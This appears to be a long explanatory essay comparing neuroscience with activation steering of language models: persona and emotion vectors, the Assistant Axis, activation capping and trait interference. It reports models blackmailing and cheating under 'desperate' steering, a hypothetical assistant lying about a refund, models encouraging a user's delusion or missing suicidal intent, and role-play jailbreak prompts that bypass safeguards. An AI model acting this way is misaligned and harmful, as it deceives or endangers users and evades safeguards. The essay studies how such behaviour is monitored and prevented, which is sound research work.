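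If that is right, the operation relieves pain partly by impairing attention, which a patient would want to know beforehand. Steering Claude Mythos Preview raised a similar question, because vectors named after emotions also changed how much the model deliberated before acting. The Luo Lab's comparison with psychiatry is fair in this respect, since psychiatrists often treat symptoms without knowing the mechanism and have to watch for other changes in the patient.

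### Patterns across many neurons

A trait direction is more like a pattern of activity across many neurons than a brain region. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes two traditions in neuroscience. The "Sherringtonian" tradition explains thought through specific neurons and the circuits they form. The "Hopfieldian" tradition, which has displaced it in much of the field, studies the space of patterns that a population of neurons can produce. The Hopfieldian view inspired representation engineering.

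One reason for the shift is that a single neuron often responds to several things. Neurons in MT, for example, respond to depth as well as motion. *A Causal Role for V5/MT Neurons Coding Motion-Disparity Conjunctions* cites stimulation experiments that link these neurons to judgements of both.

Two neurons can together encode both motion and depth if one fires at a rate of motion plus depth and the other at a rate of motion minus depth. If motion is 6 and depth is 2, the rates are 8 and 4. The motion can't be calculated from either rate alone, but half the sum of the rates is the motion (6), and half their difference is the depth (2). In the terms used for language models, motion is the direction (1, 1) and depth is the direction (1, −1), which are at right angles even though they use the same two neurons.

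An electrode that adds 4 to the first neuron's rate changes the two rates from 8 and 4 to 12 and 4. This raises motion to 8, but it also raises depth from 2 to 4. Adding 2 to each neuron's rate instead gives 10 and 6, which raises motion to 8 and leaves depth at 2. Researchers can make this kind of change exactly in a language model, because software can change every number in an activation at once. Steering can therefore be more selective than an electrode, which affects whatever neurons are near its tip.

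This advantage depends on knowing the right combination. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025), which reviews more than 100 studies, lists spuriously related concepts among the field's unsolved problems. It also recommends looking for representations that are non-linear, develop over time or span several layers. A vector taken from one layer and averaged over a response would miss much of this structure.

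Neuroscientists have the same difficulty deciding what a pattern represents. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2024) proposes four tests. The table shows how they apply to the "desperate" vector in Sonnet 4.5.

| Test | What it asks | The "desperate" vector |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Does the activity carry information about the feature? | Yes, readings are higher in desperate situations |
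| Specificity | Does the activity vary mainly when the feature does? | Unclear, because a lack of options may also raise it |
| Invariance | Does the activity stay the same when only other features change? | Partly shown for different speakers, but not for different situations |
| Functionality | Does later processing use the information? | Steering changes blackmail and cheating |

Pohl's group measures sensitivity as the mutual information between the feature and the activity, divided by the total uncertainty about the feature:

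sensitivity = I(s; r) / H(s)

Here s is the feature and r is the activity. The result is 1 if the activity always reveals the feature and 0 if it reveals nothing. Their example is a search for neurons that represent the ripeness of apples. Suppose half the apples are ripe, all the ripe ones are red, and all the unripe ones are green. A neuron that responds only to colour then scores 1 for ripeness. If the researchers add ripe green apples and compare only apples of the same colour, the score falls to 0.

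Stories about desperate characters tend to combine the feeling of desperation with a lack of options, so a vector derived from them could represent either. Researchers could help separate the two by testing the vector on stories about calm people with no options left. Until they try something like this, a developer who uses the vector to control desperation can't be sure what it controls.

### Places and patterns

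A brain region has a physical location, so a surgeon can put an electrode in it or cut it out. A trait direction is spread across nearly all the numbers in an activation, and other directions use the same numbers. Removing the sycophancy direction therefore changes nearly every number slightly, rather than removing a separate area that handles flattery. Models do have parts with fixed locations, such as layers and attention heads (separate units within each layer's attention), and some heads affect style, but a persona vector isn't one of them.

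Steering therefore tolerates inaccuracy better than electrode stimulation does. Parvizi's team lost the effect when they moved the electrode 5 millimetres, whereas a vector 60 degrees away from the ideal direction still has half its length along that direction. At twice the strength, it pushes as far along the ideal direction as the ideal vector would, but also pushes about 1.7 times that distance at a right angle to it. This helps explain how rough vectors can work, but it makes success weak evidence that researchers have found the right direction. The sideways push may also alter other traits.

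Brain regions don't match experiences as neatly as the comparison with "parts of the brain" implies. In *Causal Mapping of Bodily Awareness and Mesoscale Circuit Organization*, Lyu, Allen and colleagues (2026) stimulated 660 sites in the cingulate cortex and the neighbouring precuneus of 63 people. About 16% of the sites produced a simple sensation or movement. Another 13% produced more complex experiences, such as floating in space or the mixture of foreboding and determination that Parvizi's two patients had described. The rest produced neither, and sites a few millimetres apart could produce entirely different experiences.

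The sites' connections helped explain these differences, which location alone did not. Sites that caused simple sensations sent stronger signals to the rest of the brain than they received, and the reverse was true of sites that caused complex experiences. Connections with the posterior insula, an area deep in the side of the brain, were especially important, and neighbouring sites without them tended to produce no sensation or experience.

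A direction's effect also depends on which later parts of the model respond to it, so developers need to identify those parts as well as check whether the direction carries information.

Lyu's group also took precautions that would suit steering experiments. The researchers discarded a response if it didn't recur when they stimulated the same site again, if it didn't grow with the strength of the current, or if the participant also reported it without current. Participants reported a feeling in only 3 of 1,837 sham trials. The equivalent for a steering vector is to repeat the test on new prompts, try several strengths and compare the vector with random ones of the same length.

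The comparison is weakest for personality. Brain circuits usually have several uses, according to *Reverse inference problem*, on the website How Emotions Are Made, so a circuit that is sometimes involved in aggression or impulsivity is not a centre for either. Links between people's traits and their brains are also hard to establish. Marek and colleagues concluded in 2022 that studies relating differences in behaviour to differences across the whole brain need thousands of participants to be reliable.

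If human sycophancy has no brain region of its own, the brain gives no reason to expect a single sycophancy direction in a model. A model might still have one, because models may be organised more simply than people, and only experiments on models can settle the matter. The warning about sample size doesn't apply to experiments that compare a steered model with its unsteered version, because they study changes in one network and don't require thousands. It does apply to experiments meant to show how models in general store a trait, since a vector that works in two small models may not reveal much about others.

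### What "lighting up" can show

Neuroscientists call it a reverse inference when someone concludes from activity in a brain region that a person has a particular thought or feeling. For example, scientists know that fear tends to activate a region, so they infer fear when that region is active. The inference fails if many other things activate the same region.

In *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), Poldrack used a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons to calculate how strongly activity in Broca's area, a region associated with language, indicates that a person is using language.

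| | Region active | Region not active | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | 166 | 703 | 19% |
| Other tasks | 199 | 2,154 | 8% |

Activity was about 2.3 times as likely in a language task as in another task. This ratio, called the Bayes factor, shows how far the evidence should shift someone's opinion. A scientist who thought there was a 50% chance that the task involved language should raise that to 69% after seeing the activity, and one who started at 10% should raise it only to 20%. By a common convention, a Bayes factor between 1 and 3 is weak evidence.

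The Bayes factor also depended on the size of the region. Poldrack's main calculation used a cube 20 millimetres wide. In the same place, a 4-millimetre cube had a Bayes factor of 4.5, and a 40-millimetre cube had a factor of only 1.7. He suggested that a set of regions might be more selective than any single one. A developer could likewise read several directions together, such as "desperate" and the features for concealment.

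In 2011 *The New York Times* published an article with this mistake, which claimed from brain scans that people love their iPhones. Poldrack and 44 other neuroscientists replied in a letter that "there is rarely a one-to-one mapping" between a brain region and a mental state. The scans showed activity in the insula, which could reflect several processes, and studies of decision-making associate it more often with negative emotions than positive ones.

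Saying that a persona vector "lights up" can encourage the same mistake people make with brain regions, which is to infer a trait from activity alone. Anthropic's test showed that the "evil" vector was active before responses known to be evil. A monitor has to make the reverse inference, using the vector's activity to judge whether a response will be evil. Sofroniew and colleagues found cases where a careless reading of a vector's activity would be misleading. The "desperate" vector became active in a coding session when the model processed the fact that it had used 501,000 tokens and still had work to do. The "angry" vector was active while the model reasoned about why it should refuse to help a game company exploit young people with gambling problems.

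The problem is worse when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose that a model cheats in 100 of every 100,000 sessions, and that an alarm based on the "desperate" vector goes off in 80% of the sessions with cheating and 5% of the rest. The alarm is strong evidence of cheating, with a Bayes factor of 16. But it goes off in 80 sessions with cheating and 4,995 without, so only 1.6% of alarms are correct. A developer could reasonably use it to choose sessions for closer review, but steering the model automatically whenever it went off would alter almost 5,000 harmless sessions, with whatever side effects the steering has.

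Researchers can estimate these rates for a model much more easily than for a brain. They can run a probe on millions of ordinary texts and count how often it gives a high reading, whereas Poldrack had to rely on whatever experiments other scientists had published.

More data doesn't remove every source of error. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging study that appeared to find activity in a dead fish. The scan covered so many points that some seemed active by chance, and the standard correction for multiple tests removed them. Researchers who try many layers, traits and steering strengths and report only the best result can also mistake chance for a real effect, though testing the chosen vector on new prompts would expose the mistake. The paper argues that interpretability also has a deeper problem, which is that even a complete record of a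 model's computation can fit more than one explanation. For example, a larger sample of the same stories would not resolve the dispute over whether vectors represent emotions or situations.

### Moods, characters and memory

Sofroniew and colleagues found some similarities between their emotion vectors and human emotions. The 171 vectors differed mainly in how pleasant the emotion was and secondarily, roughly, in how intense it was. Psychologists have found the same two dimensions in people. For 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, the vectors' positions correlated with the human ratings at 0.81 for pleasantness and 0.66 for intensity. The researchers were not surprised, since a model that learns from human writing should pick up how people relate one emotion to another. The similarity shows that the vectors are sensibly arranged, but it does not show that they work as emotions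 do in a person.

An important difference is that human emotions persist. Someone who has just had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, but the vectors mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the words the model is about to produce. The researchers looked for a more lasting state by generating dialogues in which characters showed an emotion, hid it or talked about something else. They trained a probe to identify the emotion from 15 possibilities, and it was right 39% to 83% of the time, depending on the type of dialogue. Random guessing would be right about 7% of the time.

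On ordinary documents, however, the probe's readings were very low, and even the highest-scoring passages contained little obvious emotion. The researchers suspected that the probe had learned quirks of their dialogues. If the model keeps track of a lasting emotional state, it may represent that state non-linearly or draw on earlier parts of the text when needed.

A calm reading at the start of a task doesn't guarantee that the model will still be calm an hour later, when the tests keep failing, so a monitor has to take readings throughout the task. The best single moment for a reading may be just before the model replies. Readings taken then correlated at 0.87 with those during the reply, compared with 0.59 for readings at the end of the user's message. A developer also can't steer a model toward calm once and expect the effect to last. The vector has to be applied whenever it might be needed,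 unless training builds the change into the weights.

Another difference is that a person feels their own emotions from one point of view, while the model uses the same vectors for whoever is speaking. The vector for the user's anger during the user's turn is much the same as the one for the assistant's anger during the assistant's turn. A different set of vectors represents the emotions of whoever is not speaking. The researchers found nearly the same vectors when they replaced the user and the assistant with "Person 1" and "Person 2", and vectors from stories also resembled those for the current speaker.

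A high "desperate" reading may belong to a character in a novel that the model is helping to write. Steering away from desperation could spoil the novel without making the assistant any safer. Steering during the user's turn might also change how the model understands the user's feelings. A developer could avoid some of these problems by steering only while the assistant is speaking and not telling a story.

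Brains and transformers also keep track of the past in different ways. A brain maintains a state through recurrent activity, signals that keep circulating among neurons, and through chemicals that alter how neurons respond. A transformer uses attention to retrieve information from earlier positions in the text. When a passage mentions a calm friend and later refers to her as "her", the reading for her emotion at that word is low in the early layers and rises in the later ones, as the model retrieves the earlier information about her. Sofroniew's group therefore doubts that persistence is the right test of an emotional state in a transformer.

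Attention also makes a state harder to remove. Removing the "desperate" direction from one activation leaves evidence of a desperate situation elsewhere in the text, and later layers can retrieve it. Developers can intervene at every layer and position, which a surgeon could not do in a brain, but a broader intervention is more likely to disturb something else.

Human emotions also involve the body. Parvizi's patients felt determined and also felt their hearts beat faster, and some theories hold that an emotion is a response to changes in the body. A language model has no heartbeat or hormones, and its writing may not show a state such as stress either. Someone watching for outward signs, as a psychiatrist would with a patient, could therefore miss it.

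### Full access without full understanding

A model is in many ways much easier to study than a brain. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, listed the advantages in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). Researchers can record every artificial neuron without noise, on as many inputs as they like. They know the strength of every connection, and they can switch any neuron off or set it to a chosen value. They can also study the same network their colleagues study, whereas every brain is different and changes over time.

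These advantages make steering experiments much better controlled than brain stimulation. Parvizi's team could repeat a stimulation, but the patient then remembered the previous one. With a language model, researchers can run the same prompt from the same starting point with and without a vector, so any difference in the activations comes from the vector. They can also test thousands of copies of the steered model in different situations before anyone uses it. Outsiders usually can't run these experiments on a commercial model such as Claude, because only the developer has the weights.

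*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) argues that the two fields face similar enough problems for many of neuroscience's methods to be useful on models. Olah made a related appeal to neuroscientists at the Cosyne conference in March 2026, arguing that language models are easier to study than brains, so researchers who can't understand the models probably can't understand brains either. The audience applauded an openly hostile question. The neuroscientist who described the talk in *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* agreed with Olah's argument, but thought that artificial networks differ from brains in fundamental ways and that many in the audience cared more about animals.

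*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) showed that complete access to a system doesn't guarantee understanding it. Jonas and Kording applied neuroscience's standard methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip used in the Apple I and early games consoles. The simulation reproduced the state of all 3,510 transistors while the chip ran *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Engineers know exactly how this chip works, so Jonas and Kording could check whether the methods gave the right answer.

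In one experiment, they removed each transistor in turn and checked whether the three games would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some of the rest were necessary for only one game. Each of these helps carry out a simple operation, such as adding two numbers, which one game happened to need in a way the others did not. A neuroscientist who found a similar result in a brain might wrongly conclude that such a part was specific to one game, as if it were a "Donkey Kong transistor".

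A direction whose removal stops bad behaviour could mislead developers in the same way. The directions Nadaf removed during training may have carried something the model also needed for learning the narrow behaviour in the data, rather than misalignment as such. To find out what else a direction does, a developer has to remove it and test many unrelated abilities as well as the bad behaviour.

Jonas and Kording think their experiment would have revealed more if the chip had repeated a single operation, so that they could see what each transistor contributed to it. It is difficult to make an animal use only one function of its brain. Researchers can come closer with a language model, as Shih and colleagues did when they trained one to track a hidden bit whose value they always knew.

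Jonas and Kording also recommend testing methods on systems whose workings are already known before trusting them on a brain. A developer could test methods for finding character traits the same way, by training a model to flatter only users who can give it a higher rating, then looking for its sycophancy direction as usual. If steering along that direction changed how often the model flattered people but not how strongly it pursued high ratings, the method would have missed the reason for the flattery.

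## Whether each trait has one direction of its own

Steering along a sycophancy direction may reliably change how much a model flatters people but also change other traits. Quite different directions may change flattery just as much. A developer who wants to adjust one trait at a time needs to know how often each happens.

### A map of characters

Lu and colleagues, who introduced activation capping, began by mapping how models represent different characters. They listed 275 roles, from consultant and teenager to ghost and swarm, and had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play each one. For each role, a model answered 240 questions under each of five system prompts, giving 1,200 responses. The answers to these questions would depend on the character, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work. A judge model identified the responses in which the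 model had not taken on the role. The researchers discarded these and averaged the activations over the rest to get a vector for the role.

They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction at a right angle to it that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. Between 4 and 19 components, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variance between roles. They repeated the process with 240 traits, such as "calm" and "bitter", and again found a space with few dimensions. A space with 19 dimensions can contain only 19 directions at right angles to one another, so most of these roles and traits must overlap, although the remaining 30% of the variance could contain finer distinctions.

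The first component was nearly the same in all three models, and the roles' positions along it had a correlation above 0.92 between any two models. Bards, ghosts and leviathans lay towards one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants towards the other. The models' default character, the helpful assistant, lay almost at the consultants' end. Later components were less similar, and Gemma's third had almost nothing in common with the third component of the other two models.

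Lu's group defined the Assistant Axis as the mean activation of the default assistant minus the mean of the role vectors. It points in much the same direction as the first component, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at each model's middle layer. Steering away from the assistant end made models more likely to take on another identity. When Qwen was told that it was an economist and asked where it came from, it normally replied that Alibaba had developed it, but with steering it said it was born in São Paulo. Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma write mystical, theatrical prose.

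At least part of this axis exists before post-training. A version of Gemma without post-training produced nearly identical components when it read the same responses as the post-trained version. That test slightly favors a match, because the post-trained version had written the responses that both models read. In a more convincing test, the researchers took the axis from post-trained models and added it to Gemma and Llama models that had not been post-trained, while these completed sentences such as "My job is to". The completions then described more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. Post-training seems to build the assistant partly out of helpful human characters the model had already learned from its original training text.

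### Persona drift and capping

A model can leave its default character without anyone asking it to, which Lu and colleagues call persona drift. They had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed near the assistant end of the axis when they helped with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI. This drift occurred with all three of the models that played the user.

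Some of this movement may only reflect the subject of the conversation, since a good reply to a distressed person differs from a code review. But some of the conversations went badly. When one simulated user said that they were developing a theory of AI sentience and that their family was worried, Qwen called them a "pioneer of the new kind of mind". In another conversation, Llama endorsed a user's wish to leave the world behind and missed the reference to suicide.

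A model's position on the axis depended mostly on the latest message. That message's content predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next response fell, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous response. Emotional disclosures and demands that the model reflect on its own nature tended to draw it away from the assistant range, while practical requests kept it there or brought it back. In one conversation, Qwen was playing a broker of illegal information but returned to the assistant range after several ordinary how-to questions. It then refused to help with a fake passport in half of the reruns.

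To test capping, the researchers used 1,100 prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards by giving it a harmful role. Without intervention, these prompts succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kinds of question asked without a role. Capping kept the projection onto the Assistant Axis from falling below its usual level in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. It cut harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

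The researchers chose these layers and the level of the cap by comparing many settings on the same tests, so the reduction may be smaller on new prompts. They also applied capping and replayed the troubling conversations with the same user messages. Qwen no longer encouraged the delusion, and Llama recognised the suicidal user's distress.

The Assistant Axis does not separate good characters from bad ones. "Angel" and "demon" lie about equally far from the assistant, although a model playing a demon gives more harmful answers. In another test, models played a role in one turn and received a harmful request in the next. The correlation between the first turn's projection onto the axis and the rate of harmful answers was between 0.39 and 0.52, so the projection accounts for only about 15% to 27% of the variation in that rate.

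Suppose that two numbers describe each character, the first measuring its distance from the assistant and the second its malice. The assistant is at (0, 0), the angel at (5, −3) and the demon at (5, 3). Limiting the first number to 2 moves the angel to (2, −3) and the demon to (2, 3). Both are now closer to the assistant, but the demon is as malicious as before.

Capping works against these prompts because they depend on the model leaving its default character, which refuses most openly harmful requests. It would probably not stop a model that does harm while behaving like a competent assistant, such as the customer-service model that lies about a refund to close a complaint. Lu and colleagues found very few harmful responses near the assistant end of the axis, but their test used plainly harmful requests. They also think a single linear direction probably doesn't capture the whole assistant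 character.

### How overlapping traits interfere

When two trait directions overlap, steering along one also moves the activation along the other. For directions of length 1, this side effect equals the steering strength times the cosine similarity. If warmth and agreeableness have a cosine similarity of 0.5, adding 4 units of warmth also adds 2 units of agreeableness. To raise the warmth projection by 4 units without changing the agreeableness projection, a developer would have to add about 5.3 units of the warmth direction and subtract about 2.7 of the agreeableness direction. This solves the problem only if the model's behaviour follows the projections.

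Trait directions overlap in practice. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) compared seven directions in four models. The directions for honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness and corrigibility had positive cosine similarities with one another on average, and so did those for sycophancy, power-seeking and confidence. The average similarity between the two groups was negative in every model. Steering towards honesty might therefore also make a model more helpful, but it might make it less confident too.

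How much two directions overlap also depends on the layer. *ORBIT* (2026), which proposes a method for steering several attributes at once, found pairs of directions that were almost at a right angle in one layer and strongly opposed in another. Choosing a different layer therefore changes which traits interfere with each other but does not stop the interference.

*Do Personality Traits Interfere?* (Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim, 2026) provides the most direct test of whether removing the overlap solves the problem. The researchers found directions for the Big Five personality traits in a Llama and a Mistral model, each with eight billion parameters, and adjusted those directions in several ways. The strictest adjustment made all five perpendicular to one another while changing each as little as possible. The researchers then steered the models up and down along one direction at a time, interviewed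 them with a personality questionnaire, and had GPT-4o-mini score every trait from 1 to 5.

The table shows Llama's results with the five directions at right angles to one another. Each number is the score after upward steering minus the score after downward steering, so the largest possible difference is 4.

| Direction used | Agreeableness | Extraversion | Openness | Conscientiousness | Neuroticism |
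|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 3.7 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 2.8 | −3.1 |
| Extraversion | 1.3 | 3.0 | 1.9 | −0.4 | −2.5 |
| Openness | 2.7 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 1.9 | −3.0 |
| Conscientiousness | 2.6 | −1.1 | 1.4 | 2.9 | −2.0 |
| Neuroticism | −3.1 | −1.6 | −1.4 | −2.5 | 3.3 |

The openness direction changed extraversion and neuroticism slightly more than it changed openness. Putting the directions at right angles to each other hardly reduced these side effects, and it seemed to make the models' writing less fluent. In Mistral, the neuroticism direction barely affected neuroticism even before any adjustment, so overlap with other traits could not explain that failure.

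Bhandari and colleagues conclude that the traits belong to a broader social axis. Their results support this, because steering towards openness or agreeableness made the model seem better adjusted in almost every respect. Part of this pattern may come from the judge, GPT-4o-mini, which might rate a cheerful, cooperative answer highly on several traits when only one has changed. Human raters, or tests that measure each trait through different behaviour, could show how much of the interference is real. The researchers also did not compare their directions with random ones.

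Other evidence suggests that developers can reduce the interference. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* found that simply adding several trait vectors together fails, and its method removes the overlap between them in sequence. The method raised a Mistral model's extraversion and neuroticism together, although Bhandari's group found that steering towards one usually lowered the other.

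Some traits may not be separate. Yap looked for five agentic traits but found one main axis, which determined whether the model asked the user for help or acted by itself. The traits mainly affected which kind of action it took. However, Yap measured the traits only by counting tool calls, and a test that distinguished careful from reckless independence might have separated them better. Zeng and colleagues steered with two traits at once and found that the result also depends on whether the model shows either trait by default.

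### Whether single traits add up to a joint one

A developer may want to combine traits, for example to make a brainstorming assistant both inventive and critical. The usual approach is to find a direction for each trait and add the directions together. In *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead found a direction for the combination itself and then measured how much of it the single-trait directions could explain.

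The researchers used eight tendencies from Carl Jung's theory of personality, such as outward-looking intuition and inward-looking thinking. The theory is controversial among psychologists, and the researchers used it only as a set of labels. They had models play more than 2,100 fictional characters and used questionnaires to score each character on all eight tendencies. For each of twelve pairs of tendencies, they added each character's two scores and calculated the difference between the mean activations of the ten highest-scoring and ten lowest-scoring characters. They then found the weighted sum of the two tendencies' individual directions that came closest to this difference.

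The remaining distance is 0 if the single directions explain the joint direction completely and 1 if they explain none of it.

| Model | Matching single directions | Unrelated single directions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.38 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.35 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.19 | 0.38 |

Zai and colleagues describe the distances for matching directions as substantial, but a distance of 0.38 means that the two single directions account for about 86% of the joint direction's squared length. Some of the remainder could be noise, since each direction comes from only twenty characters. Estimating the joint direction twice, from different sets of characters, would show how much. The worst pair had a distance of at least 0.60 in every model, so some combinations fit the additive picture much worse than others.

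Even unrelated directions explained a good deal, especially in Gemma, which is another sign that trait directions share a component. The directions for inward-looking and outward-looking thinking were also close together in all three models, although the theory treats them as separate tendencies. The study did not test whether the weighted sum steers a model as well as the joint direction does. It also measured steering by the models' answers to a questionnaire, which can change without any change in behaviour.

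### Different directions with the same effect

Two traits can overlap by sharing a direction, but a single trait can also have more than one direction, which affects what a successful steering experiment can prove.

Suppose an activation has two numbers and the later layers use only the first. Adding (1, 0) or (1, 5) raises the first number by 1, and the extra 5 has no effect. No test of the model's output can therefore distinguish these two vectors, although they are about 79 degrees apart. The same is true of every vector (1, x), so infinitely many directions would fit the results equally well.

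Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that real steering vectors have this problem. When a vector v is added at a small strength α, the model's output scores change by approximately

change ≈ αJv

where J is a table showing how much each output score changes when each number in the activation changes. If J turns some other vector n into zero, then J(v + n) = Jv, and v + n steers the model exactly as v does.

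The argument assumes that the later layers respond smoothly, that the push is small enough for this approximation to hold, and that the later layers ignore at least one direction. It applies to researchers who steer at one layer and judge a vector only by the model's output. A researcher who also looks at the activations can compare a vector with the change that occurs without steering. If the first number rises by 1 and the second stays the same whenever the model becomes sycophantic without steering, then (1, 0) describes the natural change and (1, 5) does not.

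Because J varies from one prompt to the next, a direction that has no effect on the later layers in a conversation about cooking may affect them in one about medicine. The direction n must therefore be invisible to them on every prompt, but the proof does not establish that such a direction exists. The researchers estimate that at least 86% of the dimensions in their two models are inactive. But they calculated this from how much the activations vary, not from what the later layers respond to, and they acknowledge that they have not shown the two to be the same. Shafran and Geva's finding that later layers are sensitive to only a few dozen directions gives the idea some independent support, although the best directions in their study also changed with the context.

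Venkatesh and Kurapath also tested the idea on five traits, including politeness and truthfulness. When they added a random vector at a right angle to each trait vector, the trait scores barely changed. But the random vector changed the scores that the models gave to possible next tokens between 54% and 105% as much as the trait vector had, so the later layers did not ignore it. A trait score can therefore stay the same while other things about the output change, which is a reason to measure more than the trait.

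They also compared two methods of finding each vector. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors were more than 120 degrees apart but gave similar sentiment scores. This could mean that very different directions control sentiment equally well, or that neither vector had much effect on it.

Kocielnik and colleagues found that vectors from task instructions and vectors from a model's own choices both changed how much risk the model took. When they removed from each kind what it shared with the other, 92% of the effect remained, so at least two separate directions could change the same behaviour. The instruction vectors probably didn't represent risk-taking itself, since they worked mostly by making models choose larger numbers.

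The same study shows that a vector can look more independent than it is when it is compared with only one other kind of vector at a time. Vectors from descriptions of a risk-taking person changed how models described themselves. An average of 72% of this effect remained after removing the overlap with one other kind of vector, but only 7% remained after removing the overlap with all the others at once. Similarly, if a developer blocks one direction to prevent a behaviour, several others could still produce it.

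### Attention heads that several personas share

If traits overlap in the residual stream, they may come from the same parts of the model. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) looked for such parts in a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model and an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. They studied six personas: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and "loser", a chronically helpless persona.

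The direction of each persona vector changed abruptly after one attention layer, the 20th in Qwen and the 14th in Llama, and stayed fairly constant in later layers. Within that attention layer, the same three heads contributed most to the persona vector for all six personas.

The researchers then told Qwen to adopt a persona, and they set the outputs of the leading heads to zero, starting with these three and then adding a few in nearby layers. The persona largely disappeared, but the text stayed coherent and general knowledge scores held steady. Removing random heads did not have this effect.

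Steering only the three heads also worked better than the usual method of steering the residual stream. Among settings that kept Qwen's text reasonably coherent, it raised the average humour score to 60.7, compared with 17.8 for the usual method. It gave the best trade-off between persona and coherence in 20 of 24 comparisons across the two models.

Evil and humour both depend on these heads, so the heads are not specific to one trait. They may also do something more general than form a character. The persona in the removal experiment came from a system prompt, so the heads could be passing on the instruction about how to behave, and removing them would then stop the model from following it. Testing the heads on a trait trained into the weights, with no instruction in the prompt, would help settle this.

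Izawa and colleagues found similar heads in two larger models, with 12 billion and 30 billion parameters, but these heads were spread over several layers. A method that relies on finding three heads in one layer may therefore not work on the much larger models that companies sell.

### Emotion vectors in other models

The emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5 also overlap, because they differ mainly in how pleasant the emotion is. Several groups have checked whether this is unique to Claude. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) repeated the extraction with the same 171 emotions in two small open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. At the best layer, the vectors' main axis correlated with human ratings of pleasantness at 0.76 in Apertus and 0.83 in Gemma, close to the 0.81 in Claude. These figures are slightly inflated, since each is the highest from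 more than 30 layers.

The second axis, intensity, was much less consistent. The researchers extracted the vectors from two sets of stories, one written by each model. The correlation with human ratings of intensity never rose above 0.21 in either model with Apertus's stories, but it reached 0.45 with Gemma's, still well below Claude's 0.66. Findings about a model's emotions can therefore depend on which model wrote the stories.

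How closely the main axis matches pleasantness can also depend on the layer. In Apertus, the axis was almost unrelated to pleasantness in the first half of the model but matched it closely later. In Gemma, the match was strongest in the earlier layers and then fell sharply, although the overall arrangement of the emotions stayed similar. In both models, the direction that best captured pleasantness also changed from layer to layer. A probe fitted at one layer may therefore give meaningless readings at another, even if both layers contain information about pleasantness.

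Pleasantness is the main axis even without post-training. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) found that it accounted for 26.7% of the variance between emotions in a Gemma model that had not been post-trained, almost the same as in Claude. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) found a correlation with pleasantness of between 0.71 and 0.78 in all six Gemma 2 models it examined. A linear map fitted between two of these models could roughly predict the positions of emotions left out of the fitting.

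These results make it likely that models learn the arrangement from human writing, as Sofroniew and colleagues suspected. Van der Ben and colleagues did not steer their models, so the results do not show that the vectors influence behaviour in the same way in every model. They do suggest that steering with one emotion will often affect others. If "happy" and "loving" both lie towards the pleasant end of one axis, steering with either will also move a model towards the other.

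### Concepts that need more than one dimension

Some concepts do not fit on a line. The days of the week repeat, so a model can place them evenly around a circle. Adjacent days are then about 51 degrees apart. Tuesday and Sunday, on either side of Monday, have the same projection onto Monday's direction (0.62 on a unit circle), so a probe along that direction cannot distinguish them. Any other single direction also loses some of the circular structure.

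In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) say that a representation needs several dimensions only if it cannot be split into parts that vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or into parts that never occur together, as breeds of dog might. They searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B using sparse autoencoders and found that both models represent the days of the week and the months of the year in circles.

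The researchers also showed that models use the circles to answer questions about days and months. Given prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", Mistral answered 31 of 49 correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 143 of 144 similar questions about months. The researchers then changed the activation's position on the circle to that of another day or month, and set the rest of the activation to its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the whole activation.

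The circle may be less smooth than it looks. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved activations steadily around it at an early layer of a Llama model. The output hardly changed near each day but changed rapidly between days, as though the model had seven separate states. The space between days also did not represent the time of day. Moving halfway towards the next day shifted the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push in another direction shifted it by one or two hours.

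Days are separate, so representing anything between them would be of little use to a model, and Gupta and colleagues note that colours might behave differently. Character traits come in degrees, as colours do, so they might too. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that changing the steering strength changes a trait smoothly. A point halfway between a reserved model's activation and an outgoing one's may not correspond to a moderately outgoing model. When Frising and Balcells steered a model's extraversion, its choices of self-description also changed in steps.

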